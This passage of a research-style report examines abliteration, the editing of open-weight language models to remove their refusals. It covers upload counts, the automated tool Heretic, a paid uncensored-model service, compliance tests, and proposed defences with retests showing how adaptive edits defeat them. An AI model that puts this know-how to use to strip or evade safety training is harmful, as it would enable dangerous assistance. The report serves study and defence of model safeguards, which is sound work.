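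Llama models account for the largest number of altered versions over the whole period, but the share based on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 16.6% of uploads before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and the share based on Google's Gemma models rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. The share based on Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, although Microsoft kept releasing new ones. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove, but falling demand for Phi would lead to the same upload counts.

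A small group of uploaders accounts for most of the repositories and downloads. The 20 accounts with the most downloads host 54% of the repositories and receive 85.8% of the downloads, and the top five receive 60.6%. The most active account has 1,593 repositories, or 18.5% of the total. Judging by their names, most of the large accounts belong to individuals or small teams rather than companies. Many of them do this work routinely, and part of it is converting other people's models into more convenient formats.

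### Repackaging for home computers

An uploader may convert a model because the original file is too large for most people's computers. The most common size in the survey was 8.1 billion parameters. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes, which only just fits in the memory of a good consumer graphics card, and many computers don't have one.

Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each weight less precisely. Converting a weight from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values it can take from 65,536 to 16, so the weight has to be rounded. In practice, small groups of weights share a scaling factor, which reduces the rounding errors. At 4 bits, the 8.1-billion-parameter model needs a little over 4 gigabytes. Its answers may become somewhat worse, but it can run on an ordinary laptop, and some quantised models of this size run on phones.

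At least 4,609 of the repositories, or 53.5%, contain files in GGUF, a format for a popular free program that runs language models on home computers. The program can use a computer's ordinary memory as well as its graphics card's memory, which is slower but lets people run models too large for the graphics card alone.

People quantise and repackage abliterated models for the same reasons as ordinary ones, and those reasons are unrelated to refusal. A converted copy keeps any edits made to the original. One of the most compliant models that Sokhansanj tested was a 5-bit version, so quantisation evidently does not always restore refusals. The copies may also be easier to get than the original, because some developers require users to log in and request access before downloading a model, while third parties who upload altered versions often do not.

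The repackaged copies are numerous but seem to attract relatively few downloads. In the survey, 47.5% of the repositories whose format Sokhansanj could infer were labelled as quantised, and these received 10.1% of the downloads. Both shares may be too low because he relied on names and tags instead of inspecting the files, and counted any model without such a label as uncompressed.

### Testing 20 of the models

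A label such as "uncensored" is the uploader's claim, and nobody has checked it for most of the 8,608 repositories. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and compared them with five unaltered ones. He chose models that could run on high-end consumer hardware, one from each of a range of base models, favouring large and recent ones. The sample covers the main families and formats, but it is not random.

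He used 50 prompts that a language model drafted and he revised. They sought help with things like fraud, disinformation and discriminatory content, or advice on evading regulations. Almost all were plain requests without a jailbreak. He avoided well-known public benchmarks because people may have used those prompts to alter the models, which would make the models look more compliant than they are on new requests.

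Sokhansanj counted an answer as compliant if it gave all or part of what the prompt asked for, and counted error messages and gibberish as non-compliant. He used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. On 300 replies that he had also labelled himself, GPT-5 agreed with him about compliance 99.7% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the other judges he tried, agreed only 68.3% of the time, so the choice of judge could have changed the results considerably. However, he was the only human labeller.

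The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Models within each group varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 11.4 and 12.0 percentage points. One unaltered model, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model, complied with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%.

Compliance varied widely by subject. Unaltered models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, such as help with phishing, while altered models complied with more than 75%. The increase was smallest for prompts about bias and stereotypes. Sokhansanj suggests that people who alter models care less about removing this kind of refusal. Some prompts tested rules specific to China or the European Union, and even unaltered models often answered those about social stability in China. The unaltered models'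 overall score of 19.2% therefore does not mean that they help with a fifth of dangerous requests.

Larger models were not consistently more compliant. A model with about 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of several much larger ones. The most compliant model was a merge that answered nearly every prompt, and models whose makers had combined abliteration with fine-tuning also scored highly. The 80.0% figure therefore reflects several methods, sometimes used together, rather than abliteration alone.

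Sokhansanj concludes that removing safeguards does not have to reduce a model's ability. The test only weakly supports this, because it measured compliance rather than the quality of the answers. The altered models rarely broke down completely, as only 0.6% of their replies were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. But Young's comparisons showed that a model can write fluent replies and still have lost some of its mathematical ability.

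### Heretic and the automation of the edit

In November 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, a German software developer living in India, released Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. Heretic searches for a suitable edit itself, so users do not have to understand the model's architecture or choose a direction. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu* reports that the program collected more than 43,000 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects they like.

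Heretic had competitors, including another automated tool that a developer known as Pliny the Liberator had published by March 2026. Clubic's *Ce petit outil open source peut rendre une IA totalement sans filtre* describes it as usable without writing code. One hosted version sends the result of every edit, including the remaining refusal rate, to a shared dataset by default. The developer presents this as research into how safety training works in many kinds of model. The same data can also show which edits work best against which models, as the project's documentation acknowledges.

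In May 2026 the Financial Times tried Heretic on Meta's Llama 3.3. Its article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that the newspaper removed the model's safeguards in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The edited model then answered questions that the original had refused. The Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, also found that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered prompts about serious crimes.

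The test shows that journalists could use the tool successfully, but the article does not report how often the edited model still refused or whether its answers were correct. It also does not specify the computer or the exact version of the model, so the time is hard to compare with those that Young reports. Google responded that abliteration is a known technical challenge for all open models and that it evaluates its models before releasing them. Meta declined to comment.

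Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to take a senior employee at a leading AI laboratory, and that now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. The first claim seems exaggerated, because Labonne's article had included public code two years earlier, and fine-tuning was a cheap way to remove safeguards even before that. The need for programming and trial and error had kept out people with little technical knowledge, and automation removed it. Alice sells protection against misuse of AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

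Most of the figures for Heretic's use come from its developer, Weidmann. In May 2026 he told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 "decensored" models and had downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release. If his count covers the same kind of model as Hugging Face's list of just over 6,000, Heretic accounted for more than half of all abliterated models six months after its release, but no independent count confirms this.

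### Abliteration as a hosted service

For a long time, people who used altered models usually downloaded them. In October 2025 Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' models, and found one uncensored model among 529. By September 2026 the company Abliteration.ai was selling access to open-weight models with their safeguards removed, through a web page or API. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, mentions a modified version of GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese model.

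The company markets the service for offensive cybersecurity, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. Its co-founder, who goes by Devon, argues that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do and should be able to "move as fast as possible". Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Some cybersecurity firms find abliterated models useful for advanced red-teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. Fine-tuning also did better in David and Gervais's experiments on security tasks.

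A hosted service reaches people who cannot run a model themselves, and it can offer models too large for a home computer. The operator also regains some of the control that is lost when people download weights, because it can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Abliteration.ai offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, and it says it is working on ways to prevent violence. It launched without robust identity checks, so it could close an account without necessarily knowing who was behind it.

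### The archiving of Heretic

Weidmann released version 2.0 of Heretic in early November 2026. It added a new way of editing refusals. It also added options for changing behavior unrelated to safety, which can make a model less repetitive and less likely to flatter its users.

On 28 November Weidmann published a post titled "Farewell", in which he archived the project and stopped working on it. He named no successor and suggested that users meet on chat platforms to decide how to continue. According to DonanımHaber, he argued that AI would become a lens through which people see the world, so control over one's own models would become a matter of freedom of thought. Playing on the program's name, he ended by writing that in such times people should be proud if others call them heretics. He died that weekend, aged 41.

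He had made a similar case earlier in the year to NPR, in the report that WXXI News republished. He compared AI models to search engines and said that criminals use them because they are tools. He objected to a handful of companies deciding what a model may say, and argued that existing power structures would become permanent if only the powerful had unrestricted models. He was also working on ways to keep Heretic available in case hubs began to remove abliterated models.

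Archiving a project on GitHub stops further changes to it, but people can still read, download and copy the code. The latest version of Heretic, 2.1.0, remained available on GitHub and Codeberg, according to Head Topics' *Investigan muerte de creador alemán de Heretic en Bhopal, India*. Its licence, the AGPL, lets other developers continue the project without asking permission, provided they share their source code under the same terms. Without a maintainer, Heretic may gradually stop working on new models, particularly those with unusual architectures. The thousands of models that people have already made with it will keep working because they do not depend on the program.

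### Why the counts differ

Published counts differ in their dates, but also in what they treat as a model and which alterations they include.

| Date | Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 600 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching a broad set of terms | Sokhansanj |
| May 2026 | over 6,000 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | WXXI News |
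| July 2026 | over 6,500 | Abliterated models | Transformer |
| Undated | over 15,000 | Abliterated models, including repackaged copies | A community catalogue |
| September 2026 | over 29,000 | Models advertised as uncensored | Tech Against Terrorism |

Transformer is a publication about AI policy, and Tech Against Terrorism works with technology companies to counter terrorist use of the internet. The people who run the community catalogue follow the subject closely and update the catalogue every hour.

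The two figures from WXXI News are the best guide to growth because both refer to abliterated models on the same hub. They show a tenfold increase in about two years. The table shows an apparent fall between September 2025 and May 2026 because Sokhansanj used a much broader definition than the later count.

Copies explain much of the remaining difference. Suppose one person abliterates a model and uploads it. A second person converts it to GGUF at six levels of compression and puts all six files in one repository. A third makes three more versions and gives each its own repository. That single edit now appears in five repositories and ten model files. The community catalogue tracks every compressed version, so its total is a better measure of how many copies are available than of how many times someone has removed refusals from a model.

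If every repository with GGUF files held a repackaged copy, excluding them would leave about 4,000 of the survey's 8,608 repositories, a rough estimate of the number of distinct models. The true number could be higher, because some people who alter a model upload it directly in GGUF, or lower, because compressed copies also come in other formats.

According to WXXI News, research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that Hugging Face has more abliterated models than models with safeguards removed by other methods. This seems to conflict with the last count in the table, which suggests that abliterated models make up less than a quarter of those claimed to be uncensored (about 6,500 of 29,000). The two findings could both be correct if many of the 29,000 are repackaged copies or abliterated models under another label, or if NCITE counted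 only models whose method it could identify. The community catalogue also includes some fine-tuned models, which makes it harder to count abliterated models separately.

All these counts also depend on how uploaders describe their models. They can include models labeled "uncensored" that still refuse many requests, and miss unlabeled models that answer almost anything. They would not include the DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's prompts, because its developer never claimed to have removed its safeguards. They would also miss any model that someone edits and keeps on a private computer. Automated tools make such edits easier, so public uploads may become a less reliable guide to how many people use abliterated models.

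### Downloads and users

The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey had received 43.1 million downloads, although download counts were missing for about a tenth of them. The unaltered seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 alone had received 38.4 million. Altered models thus made up a small part of what people downloaded from Hugging Face, and a few of them accounted for most of the altered models' downloads.

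Weidmann's figures suggest rapid growth since then. He reported 13 million downloads in May 2026, and Head Topics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot* cites his figure of more than 100 million by November. The later total is more than twice what Sokhansanj found a year earlier for all kinds of altered models. Heretic may have become that popular, but Weidmann's two totals may also differ in which repackaged copies they include.

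Hugging Face publishes downloads for each repository but not how many different users made them, so even an accurate download figure doesn't show how many people are involved. A person who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts, so 50 sessions can produce 50 downloads. Someone comparing several compressed versions adds to the total with each one. The total also includes researchers who test a model and never use it again.

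Downloads can also understate use. One person may download a model once and run it every day, or share the file outside Hugging Face. A hosted service can serve all its customers from one copy. Hugging Face's figures also leave out downloads from other hubs, although Sokhansanj considers these hubs much less important for uncensored language models.

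## Can training make refusal survive the edit?

Developers can't stop people from editing a model they have downloaded, but they can train it before release so that the usual edit removes fewer refusals. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and most work well in their inventors' own tests. They often do much worse on other models or against attackers who vary the edit. Newer open-weight releases don't consistently resist abliteration either. A different approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model, which limits the harm if refusal fails.

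### Refusing without the refusal direction

If a model depends on one direction to refuse, a developer can delete that direction during safety training and teach the model to refuse anyway, which forces it to rely on other information in its activations. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called ReFAT.

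The idea came from their study of jailbreak prompts, in which they applied four kinds of jailbreak to three models. All four moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Arditi and colleagues had seen a similar effect with one suffix on one small model. A model that can refuse without the direction should therefore resist both ablation and many jailbreaks.

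ReFAT fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. While the model processes a random share of the harmful requests, ReFAT subtracts the refusal direction from the model's activations. The direction shifts as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This adds about 50% more forward passes to ordinary fine-tuning. An older method, which searches for new jailbreak prompts throughout training, needs about 1,700 times as much computation as ReFAT.

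Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. After ablation, the original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3% of the requests, while the ReFAT version did so for only 10.4%. ReFAT lowered the rate from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral 7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma 7B. Fine-tuning on the same data without deleting the direction during training left Llama's rate at 50.8%, so the extra refusal examples alone did little for that model, though they lowered Gemma's rate to 44.2%. Llama's MMLU score dropped by only 0.7 points after ReFAT.

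Ablation still affected the trained Llama's tone, and its replies often opened in a friendly, compliant way, as the original's did, before declining the request. Some adversarial suffixes also still worked, for example by pushing the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest that a more varied set of requests would give a better direction to train against. Ifebi and colleagues later found that the direction is only weakly active in some languages, which fits that suggestion.

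The test used a fairly weak form of the attack, which changed activations while the model ran. Unlike Heretic, it did not edit the weights or search for the most effective edit.

Xie and colleagues developed a similar method, DeepRefusal, which ablates the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. Young reports that DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95%. This is a relative reduction, such as a drop from 80% to 4%.

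Adversarial safety training may move refusal within a model rather than spread it over many directions. Young cites a study of one seven-billion-parameter model in which this training shifted refusal to an earlier layer, where it still occupied few dimensions. Such a defence could defeat an edit designed for the original model but remain vulnerable to one designed for the retrained model.

### Longer and more varied refusals

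Most chat models give short, similarly worded refusals. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suggest that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction. They trained models to give longer refusals that describe the topic neutrally, decline the request and explain why it is unethical. They used GPT-4o to write these refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers to keep the models useful.

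They then abliterated the original and retrained versions of three small models and asked each 550 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage refused before and after the edit.

| Model | Original | Trained on longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

Abliteration lowered refusal rates by about 80 percentage points in the original models and by at most 9.1 points in the retrained ones. The retraining itself lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. In two of the three retrained models, abliteration then lowered MMLU scores further, by 4.6 points in Llama and 5.2 in the smaller Qwen, compared with about one point in the originals. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal had become more closely tied to the models' other abilities, so removing it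 damages those abilities more.

The refusal figures may be somewhat too high. The judge model labelled replies as safe or unsafe, and 10.9% of the retrained Llama's replies after the edit were incoherent. An incoherent reply is usually safe, so some of these may have counted as refusals.

It is also unclear why the defence works. A retrained model begins its reply by describing the topic, so it may not yet be preparing to refuse at the end of the prompt, where the standard method measures activations. The edit could then fail even if refusal still depended on a single direction later in the reply. Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only edits based on the standard measurement, so their results can't show whether retraining spreads refusal across several directions or only delays it. Young cites some independent support for the idea that variety in refusals matters. In a one-billion-parameter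 OLMo 2 model, more diverse refusal openings made the associated changes in activations occupy more dimensions, and deleting a single vector then worked less well.

### Decoy directions

Another defence leaves refusal alone and interferes with the attacker's measurement. The attacker usually looks for the refusal direction in the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) adds a large, irrelevant difference between those averages, so that the attacker finds and deletes the wrong direction.

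Their method takes over a small number of neurons in the model's MLPs that normally contribute little. Each neuron reads the activation's component along the refusal direction, a, and writes a decoy vector at right angles to that direction. The length of the decoy is proportional to

βa²σ(βa)

where β is a positive constant and σ is a function that rises from 0 for large negative inputs to 1 for large positive ones. The decoy therefore grows roughly with the square of a when a is large and positive, as it tends to be for harmful requests, and nearly vanishes when a is large and negative.

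In the earlier toy example, the means for harmful and harmless requests differed by 5 along the refusal direction. Suppose a decoy adds a difference of 50 at right angles to it. The attacker's estimate comes from the combined difference, which has a length of √(5² + 50²), or about 50.2. This estimate points almost entirely along the decoy, and its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 5/50.2, or about 0.1.

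The original weights outside these neurons stay frozen, and one optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single GPU. That is 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences in the comparison used. In Llama 3 8B, the decoys cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85% to 1.8%. They cut Heretic's success rate from 88.7% to 18%, counting the most successful of 200 candidate edits. With the decoys, standard ablation succeeded less than 10% of the time in models from all six families tested.

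An attacker who adapts does much better. Muhamed and colleagues simulated one who repeatedly removes a direction and measures the remaining difference. This attack succeeded on up to 65% of requests despite the decoys, and on up to 58% against the best of the trained defences. The 18% figure therefore indicates what happens when someone runs an automated tool without adapting it. The researchers argue that such users account for most tampering, so stopping them would still be useful.

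They also assume that the attacker does no fine-tuning and has no copy of the model from before the decoys were added. A developer therefore has to add the decoys before the first release, because anyone can edit an unprotected version once it is public.

Truong's refusal aliases are also meant to mislead the attacker. The method replaces refusal-related activations with random substitutes and adjusts later parts of the model to recognise the substitutes.

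### Defences designed for other attacks

Circuit breakers, developed by Zou and colleagues, target harmful output instead of refusal. Training redirects the activations that precede harmful content, so a model that starts to produce such content should become incoherent before it gives a usable answer. This could protect a model that has stopped refusing, but whether it does depends on the attack. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *INSEP* a case where Piras and colleagues' method of ablating several directions defeats circuit breakers, but deleting one standard direction does not.

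In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates harmful fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks make little progress. Abliteration changes the weights in a different way, so there is no particular reason to expect the protection to carry over.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested whether defences against fine-tuning also protect refusal from ablation on Llama 3.1 8B. Young reports that their simple attack, which tries many single-layer edits and keeps the best, succeeded in 79% to 98% of cases despite the defences, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Kuo and colleagues also proposed a defence called ART, which trains the model to refuse while a simulated attacker ablates whichever layer hurts refusal most. Mark Russinovich notes in *Fool's Gold* (2026) that variants of ablation still got past ART 49% to 68% of the time in its own evaluation.

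Qi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack's configuration can reverse a claim that a safeguard is durable. Young cites this as a reason to distrust results from a single version of an attack. An attacker can try many edits offline and needs only one to work. If each of 20 edits had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance that at least one worked. Real edits are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a defence that stops one edit nine times out of ten could still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

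### Retesting defences on other models

The original papers use different models, attacks and judges, so their success rates are not comparable. Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase retrained six published defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked each with four kinds of weight edit and with prefilling, which forces a reply to begin with a compliant phrase. They also tested their own defence, INSEP.

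The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when replies comply more fully with forbidden requests. Directness is the share of replies that answer the question, and it shows whether the defence has damaged the model.

| Defence | Harm after standard edit | Harm after Heretic | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.987 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.988 |
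| Circuit breakers | 0.797 | 0.909 | 0.987 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.966 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.995 |

ReFAT and circuit breakers gave Qwen almost no protection. Refusal aliases appear to have worked very well, but nearly half of that model's replies no longer answered the question. In another case, a defence cut a one-billion-parameter Llama model's harm score to 0.003 but made it refuse 86% of harmless test requests.

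To account for such damage, Brugere and colleagues calculated a combined score by multiplying three numbers: one minus the average harm, the worst of three measures of reply quality (coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests), and the share of the original MMLU score that the model kept. Undefended models averaged 0.469. Every published defence scored lower than no defence on at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five.

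ReFAT's poor result is hard to reconcile with the drop from 53.3% to 10.4% in the original paper. The retest included only one of that paper's three models, Mistral 7B, and used a different version of it. It also edited the weights and let the attacker choose the best layer. Brugere and colleagues used the published default settings for each defence. When they searched for better settings on Qwen2.5 7B, the best circuit-breaker model scored 0.763, up from 0.459 with the defaults. The retest therefore shows that these defences don't transfer reliably without tuning, though they may still work with it.

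INSEP had the best average combined score on all eight models, with a mean of 0.799. It tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures. The training reduces

d = (μ_H − μ_B)² / (s_H² + s_B²)

where μ_H and μ_B are the average components along the refusal direction for harmful and benign requests, and s_H² and s_B² are their variances. In the toy example, the averages were 4 and −1. If both variances are 1, d is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moves the averages to 1 and 0, d falls to 0.5, and the two groups overlap so much that the direction hardly separates them. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals and answers, so it has to refuse by some means that the average difference does not capture.

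The researchers designed both the defence and the comparison, so independent tests would be valuable. Most of their attacks used prompts that overlap with INSEP's training data, although they also report success against an attacker with entirely separate prompts. They did not test fine-tuning or an attacker who uses optimisation to search for a new direction in the defended model. The second omission is important because Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal-controlling directions without using average differences.

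### Do newer releases resist abliteration?

Developers may already use some of these ideas without saying so, and newer models might resist the edit for other reasons. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, claimed that standard abliteration works on older models but often fails on the latest ones, and that his ARA method works better on those. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of models, each an earlier and a later release from the same family.

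Young made 100 attempts per model with each method and selected the edit that left the fewest refusals without changing the first word of harmless replies too much. The selected models then received 972 harmful requests not used in the search, and the judge model WildGuard labelled their replies. Refusal counted as harder to remove from the newer model of a pair if that model still refused more often than the older one.

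The comparison needs an adjustment because some newer models refused more before editing. The unedited Qwen2.5-32B refused 76.8% of the requests and Qwen3.8-27B refused 89.9%, a difference of 13.1 points. After direction-based edits, the newer Qwen refused 10.7 points more than the older one on average. Subtracting the original difference leaves −2.4 points, so the edits removed slightly more refusal from the newer model. The table gives these differences in percentage points for all five pairs. A positive number means the newer model refused more.

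| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based edits | ARA | Direction-based, adjusted | ARA, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | −2.4 | +21.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | +3.7 | −27.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | +36.0 | −3.3 |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | −19.2 | −18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | +0.9 | −2.2 |

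Only the OLMo pair clearly fits Weidmann's claim. Direction-based edits left far more refusals in the newer OLMo model than in the older one, but ARA did not. In the larger Qwen pair, it was ARA, not the direction-based edits, that worked poorly on the newer model. After adjustment, both kinds of edit removed more refusal from the newer Mistral model than from the older one.

Adjusting by subtraction has a drawback, because a model that refuses more at the start has more refusals to lose. Young therefore also calculated the share of requests refused by each original model that its edited version still refused. After direction-based edits, this share was 43.4 points higher in the newer OLMo model than in the older one. Among the other pairs, only the small Qwen models differed by more than 7 points, and the margin of error for that difference included zero.

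Chance affects these results considerably. The search for an edit is partly random, and Young ran it only once for each method on the larger models, so each ARA figure depends on one edit of each model. A second run on the small pair changed the refusal rates of all ten edited models, by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The ARA difference in that pair fell from 14.2 points to zero. Young allowed for this variation in two ways, and the OLMo increase was the only unadjusted difference distinguishable from the noise under both.

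The result also depended on which requests were tested. After direction-based edits, the newer model in the Gemma pair retained 49.3 points more refusal than the older one on requests for malicious code, but 6.8 points less on public sets of harmful requests.

A failed edit can also give a false impression of safety. After the simplest direction-based edit, Gemma 4 31B still refused 90.1% of harmful requests, about the same as the unedited model's 89.3%, but ARA reduced the rate to 0.6%. Even a successful edit may not be the best available. One public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of requests, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's edits. The refusals that remain after a limited search therefore don't show how well a model would withstand a more determined attacker.

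None of this shows what the developers did in training. The later models also differ from their predecessors in size and architecture. OLMo's resistance could come from its safety training, but the comparison can't establish that.

### How reliable are keyword counts?

Heretic chooses among edits by counting refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens of each reply, and uploaders often advertise the count. Across 42 edited models, refusal rates based on these counts were on average only 0.5 points higher than WildGuard's, although Young had expected the counts to miss many refusals.

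The average conceals large errors in both directions. The two measures differed by an average of 7.0 points per model, and the difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 42 models. A keyword count misses refusals phrased in unusual words and, as in Young's 2025 comparison, can mistake disclaimers for refusals. Disclaimers were miscounted more often when the search covered the whole reply instead of the first 100 tokens. The keyword counts then exceeded WildGuard's by 8.4 points, mainly because safety warnings often come late in an answer.

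Editing seems to make the problem worse. Young measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For whole replies, agreement between keywords and WildGuard fell from 0.73 in the original models to 0.40 in the larger edited ones. Agreement between WildGuard and a second judge model was much higher, at 0.82. But two judges can make the same mistakes, and no person checked the replies, so we don't know which measure was right in any given case.

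These errors can change a study's conclusions. On the 100 prompts that Heretic uses during its search, ARA appeared to leave an average of about 20 more refusals on newer models than on older ones when refusals were counted by keyword. On the separate test requests, WildGuard's labels showed little overall difference. The keyword counts can also affect the edited model, because Heretic may select an edit that removes the stock phrases but leaves other refusals.

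### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

All the defences above try to stop a model from giving harmful answers. If they fail, the user gets whatever the model knows. Developers can instead filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the pre-training data, so that the model doesn't learn from them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) argue that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models.

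The argument is strong against abliteration in particular, because the edit adds no knowledge to the model. An abliterated model that never learned a subject would answer questions about it, but often incorrectly, like the smallest model in Carleo and colleagues' experiments. To restore the missing knowledge, an attacker has to find suitable documents and train the model on them, which takes more data and expertise than the edit.

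Developers have to filter training data before pre-training, the most expensive stage of development. If they find a gap in the filter afterwards, the model has already learned from the documents that got through, and they might have to repeat the whole stage to fix it. Filtering also does nothing for models already released.

A narrow filter may leave enough related material for the model to work out what is missing, while a broad one removes knowledge that legitimate users need. Vaccine research, for example, uses much of the same biology as biological weapons research. The problem is even harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

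A model doesn't need specialised knowledge to carry out many harmful requests. A model that can write a polite email can also write a threatening one, and a model that can write advertisements can produce disinformation. Removing every example of persuasion or hostility from the training data would be impractical and make the model much less useful.

Users can also supply the missing information themselves by pasting a scientific paper into the prompt or connecting the model to a search engine, and a capable model may be able to explain and apply what it reads. Filtering is therefore most useful when the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere or takes expertise to assemble.

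Developers can also shape a model's behaviour during pre-training, before it becomes a chat model. Young cites an experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the version with the full set of pre-training safety measures resisted abliteration best. The experiment covers only one small model, so it is weak evidence about the much larger models developers now release.

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing refusal. The developer trains the model to give false answers to most hazardous requests once refusal has been removed. An attacker who measures success by counting refusals would see nothing wrong. But someone expert enough to check the answers might notice the errors, and the true information may still be in the weights. Russinovich suggests combining this method with decoy directions, so that an attacker would have to overcome both.

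## What are abliterated models used for, and what harm is documented?

Most people run abliterated models on their own computers, so nobody has a full record of how they use them, but the uses that uploaders advertise give a rough idea. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored text models on Hugging Face and sorted almost all of them by the uses named in their tags and descriptions. The largest group, 5,056 models, offered general uncensored content, while 3,446 offered adult role-play and 413 offered offensive cybersecurity. Some models belonged to several groups. The researchers could identify only 548 models as abliterated, so these figures describe uncensored models in general.

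Tests clearly show that abliterated models answer dangerous questions, and scattered reports describe criminals and extremists seeking or selling uncensored models. But none of the main investigations, by Tech Against Terrorism, Lin and colleagues, and the US broadcaster NPR, reports a crime that an abliterated model demonstrably made possible.

### What edited models say in tests

Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, abliterated five safety-trained models for the security company Alice and gave each 110 adversarial prompts. Their compliance rate rose from 5.8% before the edit to 98.0% afterwards. Lin and colleagues tested 12 abliterated models that other people had uploaded. Those models answered 68.0% of harmful prompts without a recognisable refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for the models they came from. The prompts and scoring differ, so the two results are not directly comparable,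 but the second probably better reflects the models people were downloading in 2025.

The largest test is the second edition of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, published in October 2026. According to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*, the organisation tested 162 models on 627 questions that a terrorist might need answered, and ranked 134 of them. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, each model received a score out of 100 for how consistently it refused, with more weight on more severe subjects. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Three in five models failed, including every abliterated one. Open-weight models that still had their safeguards scored about as well as closed ones.

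Under this rule, a single complete answer fails a model, so very different models can fail. An abliterated model that answers nearly everything fails. A model that gives a complete answer to only one mass-casualty question in 200, at random, still has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of failing a test with 100 such questions.

The scores separate these cases better. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards, so the edit almost certainly removed its refusals. However, a model could get a very low score by answering every question confidently and incorrectly. Tech Against Terrorism acknowledges that its test shows only whether a model supplies the requested content, not whether anyone could use that content. It also found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot.

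### Reports of criminal and extremist use

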